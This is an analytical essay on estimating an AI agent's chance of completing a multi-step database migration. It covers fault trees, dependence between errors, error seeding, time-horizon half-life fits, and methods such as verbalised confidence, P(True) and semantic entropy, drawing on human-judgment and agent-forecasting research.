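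The agent may also lack a fact, or have one that does not apply. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested how well agents predicted past events using only material published before they happened. Some agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements, some followed a public consensus that proved wrong, and some applied correct evidence to the wrong case. In the database move, an agent would make this last mistake if it followed accurate instructions for an older version of the software.

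Using tools adds sources of error. *AJ-Bench* (2026) sorts the failures of agents that judge other agents' work into four types: they did not use a tool they needed, used the wrong one, misread its output, or reasoned badly from correct evidence. In all four, the tool may be working correctly. Lin and colleagues point out that when a tool or server is at fault, the model cannot estimate the risk by introspection. The company would have to measure it, for example by counting how often the connection between the two servers dropped last month.

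Early errors matter more than late ones because the agent builds on its own previous output. Lin and colleagues warn that agents can make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly. In the database move, a wrong belief about which machine is live could lead the agent to copy stale data, back up the wrong disk and delete the one it should have kept. The tree gives each of these errors its own probability, even though a single early mistake would make all of them likely.

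Agreement between agents can be falsely reassuring. Suppose one agent copies the tables and another, running on the same model, writes the comparison. If the model wrongly treats a certain kind of table as safe to skip, the first agent will skip it and the second will not look for it. Nuclear engineers call this a common-mode failure. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, cite the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama, where the cables of several safety systems ran close together and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

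THERP has a rough correction for people who share an error in this way, with five levels of dependence from zero to complete. At the "high" level, a check that would miss a fraction m of errors by itself misses (1 + m)/2 of them. The comparison in the fault tree would then miss 62.5% of faulty copies instead of 25%. The chance of an unnoticed faulty copy would rise from 5% to 12.5%, and the success estimate for the whole move would fall from 85% to 78%, even though the chance of either event on its own is unchanged.

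### Out of sight, out of mind

The tree also omits any problem that nobody thought of. The company could add a line called "all other problems", but it would have to decide how large to make it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people judge that size.

Some college students saw a full fault tree for a car that will not start, with six main branches and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, after reading a warning that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. If the students who saw the shortened tree had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems".

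| Share of starting failures | Full tree (93 students) | Without starting system, ignition and mischief (29) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
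| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| All other problems, if students had allowed for the missing branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree gave 39 points to the branches that were missing from the middle group's tree. The middle group added only about 6 of those points to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches still shown. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

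The instructions may partly explain this. They described the branches on the page as "major deficiencies", so students could reasonably have assumed that anything missing was minor. Professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, had less reason to rely on that description. They put 6.0% under "all other problems" with the full tree and 21.5% with the shortened one, for which the right figure was 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. By my calculation, though, the mechanics recovered about 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students given the same tree, but the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people.

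Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of cause that experienced engineers repeatedly leave out, including human error and the way a system behaves as a whole. For example, the DC-10 airliner failed on several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Safety measures can also change what people do. Dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, so floods become rarer but each one does more damage. A company could make a similar mistake if it stopped checking its bills by hand because the agent now runs a comparison.

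### Why a longer list raises the estimate

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. When someone unpacks a description by naming the possibilities inside it, its support usually grows, because each possibility brings to mind evidence that the general description did not.

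Suppose "the move fails" has a support of 1 and "the move succeeds" a support of 9, so the judged chance of failure is 10%. Now someone describes failure as "rows go missing, billing breaks, the old data is lost, or something else goes wrong", and the four parts have supports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The move hasn't changed, but the support for failure is now 1.8, and its judged chance rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%. Unpacking success has the opposite effect. If success then becomes "the agent gets everything right, or makes a mistake and repairs it", with a support of 12, the judged chance of failure drops to 1.8/13.8, or about 13%.

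A list of risks can therefore distort an estimate in either direction, because people may give too much weight to the causes it names and too little to the ones it omits. Fischhoff and colleagues also found the first effect with the car, where people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two. Tversky and Koehler found that the sum of the judged parts exceeds the judged whole by less when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask how many of 100 similar moves would fail. All of this evidence comes from people, and a language model may not behave the same way.

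### Estimating what the list lacks

The company can estimate how many causes are missing by planting errors, a technique that software engineers call error seeding. An engineer hides 20 mistakes in the written plan for the move, such as a wrong file path or a missing step, and asks the agent to find everything wrong with the plan. The agent finds 15 of the 20 planted mistakes and 12 real ones. If it finds real mistakes as easily as planted ones, the 12 are also about three quarters of the total, so there are

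12 / (15/20) = 16

real mistakes, of which the agent missed about four. With only 20 planted mistakes the estimate is rough. The agent's true rate of finding them could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%, which puts the total between 13 and 24. A greater danger is that planted mistakes are easier to find, because the engineer can plant only the kinds that come to mind. If real mistakes were half as easy to find, there would be about 32 of them.

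Two separate lists make planting unnecessary. Ecologists count fish in a lake like this, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one list has 12 possible causes of failure, another has 10, and 8 appear on both. The second list contains 8 of the 12 causes on the first, or two thirds. If it contains two thirds of all causes, its 10 entries imply a total of

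12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

The two lists together name 14 different causes, so only one seems to be missing.

This works only if a cause's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Two lists by the same model don't meet that condition, because causes that are obvious to the model tend to appear on both and causes it usually overlooks tend to appear on neither. Suppose there are 30 causes, and the model lists each of 10 obvious ones with a probability of 90% and each of 20 obscure ones with a probability of 10%. Each list will have 11 entries on average, with about 8.3 in common, so the formula gives an estimated total of 11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 14.6. The two lists together contain about 13.7 different causes, which makes them look nearly complete even though they omit more than half of the 30.

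It would be better to compare the model's list with one from an engineer or from records of past accidents. A list from a different model might help less, if both models learned from much the same text. If the company asks one agent about networks and another about billing, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will instead give far too high a total. Someone also has to decide whether "the connection drops" and "network failure" are the same cause.

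Even a correct count of the missing causes does not give their probability, since one overlooked cause can lead to more failures than ten others. Records of past failures are more useful for that. Suppose the company has records of 40 failed moves, and 10 of them failed for a reason that is not in the fault tree. The tree's 15.1% would then cover only three quarters of the failures, and the full chance of failure would be about 20%. A method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's also gives an estimate for causes that the company has never seen. If 6 of the 40 failures had a cause that occurred only once, then about 6/40, or 15%, of future failures will have a new cause.

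A count of past successes and failures covers every cause of failure, including those nobody has thought of. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir was first filled. Even an engineer who could not think of any way a particular dam might fail would have done well to start from that figure.

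### Does making a list improve the number?

A premortem is an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and then explain why. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested a premortem instruction and 36 others on four language models from 2024. They asked the models 100 questions about what would happen by the end of that year, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea, and compared each instruction with a plain request for a probability.

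In a simple comparison, the premortem lowered the models' Brier scores, where lower is better, by 0.013 from averages of between 0.208 and 0.227. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of instructions tested, and it shrank to 0.008 in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and between models. Asking models to state the sources of uncertainty did slightly less well than the premortem, and asking them to break the event into parts made scores slightly worse, but neither effect was significant. In a second study, which added two reasoning models, a premortem combined with imagined scenarios scored 0.004 worse than the plain request.

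The premortem also did not make the models more cautious. Their average forecast was 46.9%, compared with 45.3% for the plain request, and their forecasts were slightly further from 50%. Support theory suggests a possible reason. The premortem wording in a later combined prompt from Schoenegger and colleagues asked for an explanation of an imagined success as well as an imagined failure, so it unpacked both sides. Instructions to start from the frequency of similar past events did better, lowering the score by 0.016 to 0.019. This effect remained significant in the simple comparison, but not in the main analysis.

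How an agent combines the items on its list may matter more than whether it makes one. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system in which an agent starts from a base probability and adjusts it for separate factors. The system's Brier score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0824 without a check that the factors were independent, and to 0.0815 when the agent weighed the factors in a narrative instead of by a fixed calculation. The differences are small, but they fit the fault tree result, where treating dependent events as independent changed the answer by seven points.

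An agent can also make a good list and then ignore it. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes forecasts by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Asked whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election, the agent noted that the primary had drawn 1.1 million voters and that general elections usually drew 1.22 times as many, which gives about 1.34 million. But it called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. The agent also correctly described how the UN Security Council could adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and cited a precedent, but gave this an 8% chance.

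The election forecast is the clearer contradiction, though 1.34 million is so close to the threshold that the calculation justified a probability only somewhat above 50%. The 8% forecast in the Security Council case was not necessarily inconsistent with the analysis, because describing a route to an outcome does not make the outcome likely. In a third case, which resembles the shortened fault trees, the agent was 85% sure that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value by the end of the year, and it lost about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs about reasons for a fall and a single bullet point about the election result that prevented a larger one. These cases come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

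Forecasts of world events are only indirect evidence about an agent's estimates of its own success, because an agent cannot influence a mayoral election but can act on the risks it lists in its own work. If it lists an incompatible software version, it can check the version before it starts, which largely removes that risk. A risk it has not thought of remains, and the agent will probably not guard against it while working. As the agent gets better at dealing with the risks on its list, a larger share of its remaining failures comes from risks it did not list.

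*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, provides more direct evidence. Each model read the log of its own finished run, then had to predict its score on hidden test cases and name the main risk. The prompt pointed out the contrast between the hidden cases and the ones available during the work. Every model still overestimated its score, by 13 to 40 points on average. Where the hidden cases differed by design, the models predicted only 27% of the drop in their scores. Naming a risk was not enough to correct the estimates, and the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because every model had to do it.

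## How do the chances of error at each step combine?

The fault tree for the database move had only six events. The move has about 30 steps, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them. So the company might instead estimate the chance of success at each step and combine the estimates.

In the simplest case, every step has the same chance of success, no step affects another, and one failed step ruins the move. The chance that a 30-step move succeeds is then the chance for one step raised to the 30th power. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole move succeeds about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time, and at 97%, 40%. In this range, a change of one percentage point per step changes the total by 14 to 19 points. To complete the whole move 85% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps, or about one error in every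 185 steps.

A step's error rate is hard to measure that precisely. Suppose the company watches 1,000 steps and counts 20 errors. The true error rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%, which puts the success rate for a 30-step move between 39% and 70%. The company would learn almost as much by watching 33 whole moves, about 1,000 steps in total, and counting how many succeed.

### When one step affects another

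Multiplying the steps' ordinary success rates is correct only if a success at one step makes success at the next neither more nor less likely. The exact formula is the chain rule of probability, which uses a different set of rates:

P(move succeeds) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 succeeded) × … × P(step 30 succeeds | steps 1 to 29 succeeded).

If a move succeeds exactly when every step does, its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of succeeding given that all the earlier ones did. This holds however the steps affect each other. The later steps' chances are harder to measure because only moves without an earlier error provide evidence about them. Lin and colleagues point out that this evidence shrinks quickly as procedures get longer. In a move with 30 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time, only about 56 of 100 rehearsals would reach the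 last step without an error, and on average about one of those would fail there.

For two steps, the effect of dependence fits into one formula. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. If the correlation ρ between their outcomes is 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The chain rule gives the same answer, because the second step succeeds 95% of the time after the first succeeds (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855) and only 45% of the time after it fails.

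Positive correlation between errors raises the chance of overall success when every step has to succeed, because the errors cluster in fewer moves. It lowers that chance when one step is supposed to catch another step's error. In the fault tree, for example, a move failed only if the copy was faulty and the comparison missed the fault, and dependence between the two lowered the estimate from 85% to 78%.

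### A calibrated agent with the wrong total

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show how far the product of step estimates can be from the true chance of overall success. An agent has to complete two steps, and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that states 50% for each is perfectly calibrated at every step. Multiplying its estimates gives 1/4, but the true chance of overall success is 1/2. In the other version, the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The same estimates are still perfectly calibrated, but the agent can never succeed at both steps.

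Multiplying gives the wrong answers because the agent's 50% for the second step doesn't account for whether the first succeeded. If the agent gave the chance that the second step succeeds when the first has, it would state 100% in the first version and 0% in the other. Multiplying these by the 50% for the first step would then give the right answers, 1/2 and 0.

One reply to the paradox redefines a successful step. In the coin example, a step succeeds if it achieves its local goal. Under what Lin and colleagues call a survival convention, a step succeeds only if the whole procedure can still succeed afterwards. In the version where overall success is impossible, the first step then never counts as a success, because heads makes the second step fail. The agent's 50% estimate for the first step is no longer calibrated, so that half of the paradox disappears.

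The survival convention doesn't completely remove the problem, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it does. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, each still succeeds half the time under the new definition. An agent that states 50% for each step still gets a product of 1/4, when the true chance that both succeed is 1/2. The agent would also need to make its second estimate conditional on success at the first step.

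The survival definition also has a drawback, because nobody can observe during the work whether a step has succeeded. If the agent backs up the wrong machine at step 3 and carries out the next 20 steps correctly, an engineer watching step 4 can mark it as done under the local definition. Under the survival definition, the engineer would have to know whether the move could still be saved, which is close to what the company was asking the agent to estimate.

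### How much a small correlation matters over 30 steps

For longer procedures, Lin and colleagues derive a limit on the error from multiplying ordinary success rates. Write pₖ for the ordinary success rate of step k, qₖ for its success rate after a clean run of earlier steps, and R for the true chance that all T steps succeed. Then

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

The size of each gap is

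qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁),

where Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that all the steps before k succeed and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and a clean run up to that point. The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer, so the same correlation matters more late in a procedure than early on.

Suppose 30 steps each succeed 98% of the time, and success at each step after the first has a correlation of only 0.1 with success at all the earlier steps. If every earlier step has succeeded, the chance of success is 98.2% at step 2 and 99.0% at step 30. The chance that all 30 steps succeed is then 67%, compared with 55% if the steps were independent. Assuming independence therefore gives an error of 12 percentage points, within the formula's limit of 20 for this case.

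One likely cause of positive correlation is that an agent's mistakes become part of the record it works from. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent acts on an uncertain belief and then treats the result as an established fact at the next step. Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation in agents working in a simulated household, where multiplying the steps' success rates gave too low an estimate of overall success.

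If later steps are more likely to succeed after a clean run, the product of the steps' true success rates is lower than the chance that the whole task succeeds. So when the product of an agent's stated confidences is too high, this positive dependence can't be the reason, and the company should suspect the stated confidences.

Zhang and colleagues summarise an attempt by the agent's confidence at its last step, its lowest confidence at any step, or its average confidence, rather than by multiplying its confidence across steps. For an ordinary agent on simulated household tasks, the lowest confidence had the smallest calibration error, at 0.255, compared with 0.286 for the average and 0.306 for the last step. On a simulated web shop, all three errors were between 0.329 and 0.342. None of these rules takes account of the number of steps. If an agent has a 98% chance of success at each of 30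 independent steps and states that confidence each time, every rule gives 98%, but the chance that all 30 steps succeed is 55%. The rules can therefore be accurate only if the agent's stated confidence at each step already allows for the risks at earlier and later steps.

### One mistake that spoils every step

The success rates of individual steps are a poor guide to the chance that a whole task succeeds, because one mistake can make many steps fail. For example, each step in a 30-step task might succeed 98% of the time overall, but some or all of the failures might come from misreading an instruction at the start, which can ruin all 30 steps.

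| Source of the 2% failure rate at each step | Chance that the whole move succeeds |
|---|---|
| Separate mistakes at each step | 55% |
| Half from one misreading, half from separate mistakes | 73% |
| All from one misreading | 98% |

The success rate for the whole move could even be as low as 40%, if no two errors ever occurred in the same move. A 98% success rate at each step is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 98% for the whole move.

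The 98% may not include the risk that the agent misreads the request, because the company may have measured success only on single steps with clear instructions. If so, a 5% chance of a misreading would lower the 55% chance of success to 52%. Running the move again would not help much if the agent read the request the same way.

### Mistakes that the agent repairs

So far, one failed step has been enough to ruin the move, but an agent can sometimes repair its mistake. Lin and colleagues state that their results do not cover agents that retry or change their plans, because such agents can still succeed after a failed step.

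If the agent makes an error at 2% of steps but catches and repairs 80% of those errors, 0.4% of steps leave an unrepaired error. The chance of success over 30 steps then rises from 55% to 0.996³⁰ ≈ 89%. This result depends heavily on the 80% repair rate, which is illustrative because no published measurement supports a particular figure.

| Errors per step | No repairs | Half repaired | 80% repaired |
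|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 86% | 94% |
| 2% | 55% | 74% | 89% |
| 3% | 40% | 64% | 83% |

An agent that makes three times as many errors as another can still be the better choice if it repairs most of them. An agent with a 3% error rate that repairs 80% of its errors completes 83% of moves, while one with a 1% error rate that repairs nothing completes 74%.

The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to repair and that repairs cause no new damage. Some steps in a database move are hard to undo, such as deleting the old data. If errors at three of the 30 steps cannot be repaired, the chance of success falls from 89% to 84%. Including the 5% chance that the agent misreads the request, which it would probably not notice, lowers the chance of success to 80%. Better repairs at the other steps could raise it to at most 89%, because misreadings and errors at the three irreversible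 steps would still cause failures.

### Do agents have a half-life?

If every step has the same independent chance of failure, success rates should fall exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes about half of its 34-step procedures and 80% of its 11-step procedures. The length at which it completes 80% is about 0.32 times the length at which it completes half, and this ratio would be the same for any other step success rate.

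Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents behave like this. He measured length by the time a skilled person would need, so that each minute of human work plays the part of a step. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

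where T₅₀ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord compared this to the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times T₅₀.

Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered the ratio of 0.25 close enough to fit a half-life, given the noise in the data. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The shape alone does not show this, because an agent that repairs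 80% of its errors at every step also has a half-life, which is 173 steps instead of the 34 it would be without repairs.

The constant-hazard prediction fits a later model much less well. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

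Part of the gap could come from how METR calculates the figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both horizons are points on a single curve fitted to all of a model's results. A few surprising results on very long or very short tasks can therefore change the 80% figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But even if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's 50% horizon by 20% and left its 80% horizon unchanged, the ratio would rise only to 0.12.

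Newer data also mostly show ratios below Ord's prediction. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) refitted METR's curves, and the slopes for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on the original tasks imply ratios of about 0.27 and 0.29. METR has since enlarged its collection to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). On these, nine of the ten most capable models in Zhao's analysis had a ratio of 1/4 or less. Results for the newest models may not settle the matter, because METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

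Ord changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* put the typical value at about 0.6. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, which only partly explains Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09. Ord was puzzled that the fitted k for Opus 4.5 was close to that of other models, and suggested that the data for a single model may be too noisy.

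The choice of curve greatly changes the estimated task length at high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while k = 0.6 gives 15 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore cannot extend any of these curves to determine how long its tasks can be.

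### Hard tasks and easy tasks of the same length

The hazard may seem to fall only because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord noted in a footnote to his original proposal that averaging over such tasks would have this effect. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of half an hour on the hard 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the easy 60%. It would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 28 minutes, and on 50% of those that take 4 hours 46 minutes. These figures are almost the same as METR's for Opus 4.5. Most of the agent's failures on short tasks are on hard ones. On long tasks it has almost no chance at the hard ones, so its average success rate falls only as slowly as its rate on the easy ones.

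There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines repeated runs by 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. If success depended only on the system and the length of the task, all of a system's runs at a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI systems, whereas an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 15 minutes would have succeeded at 91% of 2-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute ones.

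It also matters whether the company means 80% on average or 80% on a particular kind of task. In the example with two kinds of task, the average success rate drops to 80% at 28 minutes, but the agent stays above 80% for up to 5.8 hours on the easier and more common kind. Zhao cites a similar result from Jonas Moss's post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, where allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

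Zhao proves that METR's type of curve can never show that the hazard falls within tasks. Whenever the ratio between the horizons is below 1/4, as it is for Opus 4.5, the same curve could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards.

But repeated runs of the same task can help to tell these apart. If the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs are as likely to both succeed as one two-hour run is to succeed. This remains true on average across hard and easy tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a run, the two one-hour runs are less likely to both succeed, because each goes through the early part, when the hazard is highest, and if the hazard rises, they are more likely to.

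Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model. For the five most capable models in the original data, the results suggested a rising hazard, even when he compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the newer data, nine of ten models showed the same pattern, but none did when he used only tasks that people had been timed completing. By his median estimate for the most capable models, two successes on one-hour tasks were about as likely as one success on a task of 1.3 to 1.4 hours, rather than the two hours that a constant hazard would give.

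A rising hazard could mean that mistakes accumulate during a task, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao notes that one cannot tell from METR's data which explanation is right, and that his test depends on assumptions he could not check, such as the same mix of difficulty at every task length. To settle the question, someone would have to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

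These differences between tasks make a rehearsal valuable to the company. Suppose its move is about as long as the agent's 50% horizon and belongs to a group like METR's GPT-5 tasks, in which the agent always succeeds at a third, always fails at a third, and succeeds half the time at the rest. One successful rehearsal on a faithful copy raises the chance of success from 50% to 83%, because the move is then probably one at which the agent always succeeds.

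## Where does a language model's confidence number come from?

A language model writes a confidence number such as "85%" the same way it writes any other text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To compute these probabilities, the model passes the text through dozens of layers, each of which produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token.

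The company can get a confidence figure out of this process in four ways.

| Method | What counts as confidence | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | The number the model writes | One more question |
| P(True) | The probability of the token "True" when the model judges its own answer | One more question and access to token probabilities |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers mean the same thing | Several more answers and a way to compare them |
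| Probe | The output of a small classifier trained on activations | Access to the model's internals and past attempts with known outcomes |

### Asking the model for a number

Verbalised confidence takes only a few more tokens to produce. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that it also works with most commercial models, which do not provide access to their token probabilities. But the model generates the number as it does any other text, and nothing in that process forces the number to match a success rate.

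In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained language models to express their confidence in words on arithmetic problems. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to give its confidence as a percentage, but did not see the gains they had hoped for and turned to other methods. Later researchers looked for better ways to ask models for their confidence. Tian and colleagues had models consider several possible answers in 2023, and Xiong and colleagues combined results from several responses in 2024, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026). The numbers in this work often clustered near the top of the scale, however well the model performed.

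These studies mostly concerned single questions. Since then, agents have taken on whole procedures, and the method has not clearly worked as well for them. Lin and colleagues recorded the stated confidence of agents running on four models, in attempts of up to 50 steps. Their stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number.

### Asking whether its own answer is true

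For P(True), the model reads a question, its own answer and two options, "True" and "False". Its confidence is the probability it gives to "True". If that probability is 0.62, the confidence is 62%, whichever option the model would have written. This gives more detail than a yes-or-no answer, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Without examples, its P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Twenty worked examples in the prompt made it reasonably well calibrated, but helped it less in telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, but less so for long answers such as computer programs. It may help even less with procedures such as a database move, whose records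 are much longer.

One weakness of P(True) is that the model judges the answer with the same knowledge that produced it. A model that has learned from an outdated manual will answer from the manual and then judge the answer true. Kadavath and colleagues add that a language model usually has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from someone else's. P(True) is therefore a judgment about the text, and it would be the same if a person had typed the answer.

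### When seven of ten answers agree

Suppose the company asks the agent which version of the database software its billing program needs. It asks ten times, with some randomness, and gets these answers:

| Meaning | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version 14 | "14" (three times), "Version 14" (twice), "It needs 14", "Billing requires version 14" | 7 |
| Version 15 | "15", "Version 15" | 2 |
| Version 16 | "It runs on 16" | 1 |

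A program that compared only the wording would count seven different answers, the most common of which came up three times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead group answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model decides whether they do. The semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In its simplest form, with p for each group's share of the answers, it is

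−Σ p ln p = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80.

The entropy of the grouped answers would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all had different meanings. Without the grouping, it would be 1.83, so more than half of the apparent uncertainty is only about how to phrase the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple maths problems. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe. The models dated from 2023 and had at most 70 billion parameters. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may differ for current models.

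The seven matching answers estimate how often the model answers "version 14", which is different from a 70% chance that version 14 is right. The estimate is rough, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A thousand answers would measure the rate precisely but provide no new evidence about the billing program. The majority answer would be right every time the company asked if the program needs version 14, and wrong every time if it needs version 15. To turn the agreement into a probability, the company would have to collect many questions on which seven of ten answers agreed and check how often the majority was right. That could be 90% of the time or 40%.

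The share also depends on a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Suppose the model gives the tokens "14", "15" and "16" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "14" comes up in about 91% of answers (0.49/0.54). Agreement rises by 21 percentage points, although the model's knowledge is the same.

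A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all mean the same as the original wrong one. They measured how well several methods separated such errors from correct answers to trivia and science questions, using four models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges below are AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

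| Method | Errors that varied between answers | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because an error repeated 15 times has an entropy of zero, the same as a correct answer repeated 15 times. P(True) and the probes don't count matching answers, so their lower scores are more informative. They suggest that repeated errors are harder to detect with any method.

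Larger models may not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that varied between answers became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors did not. But different models often made different mistakes. One model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model from another developer had a self-consistent error. The company may therefore learn more from one answer from a different model than from ten from the same one.

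### Sampling a whole procedure

A model can answer a question about software versions ten times in seconds, but attempting the database move ten times takes about 300 steps and ten copies of the old server. After running those attempts, the company could check how many of the moves worked, so agreement is useful mainly when nobody can check the result.

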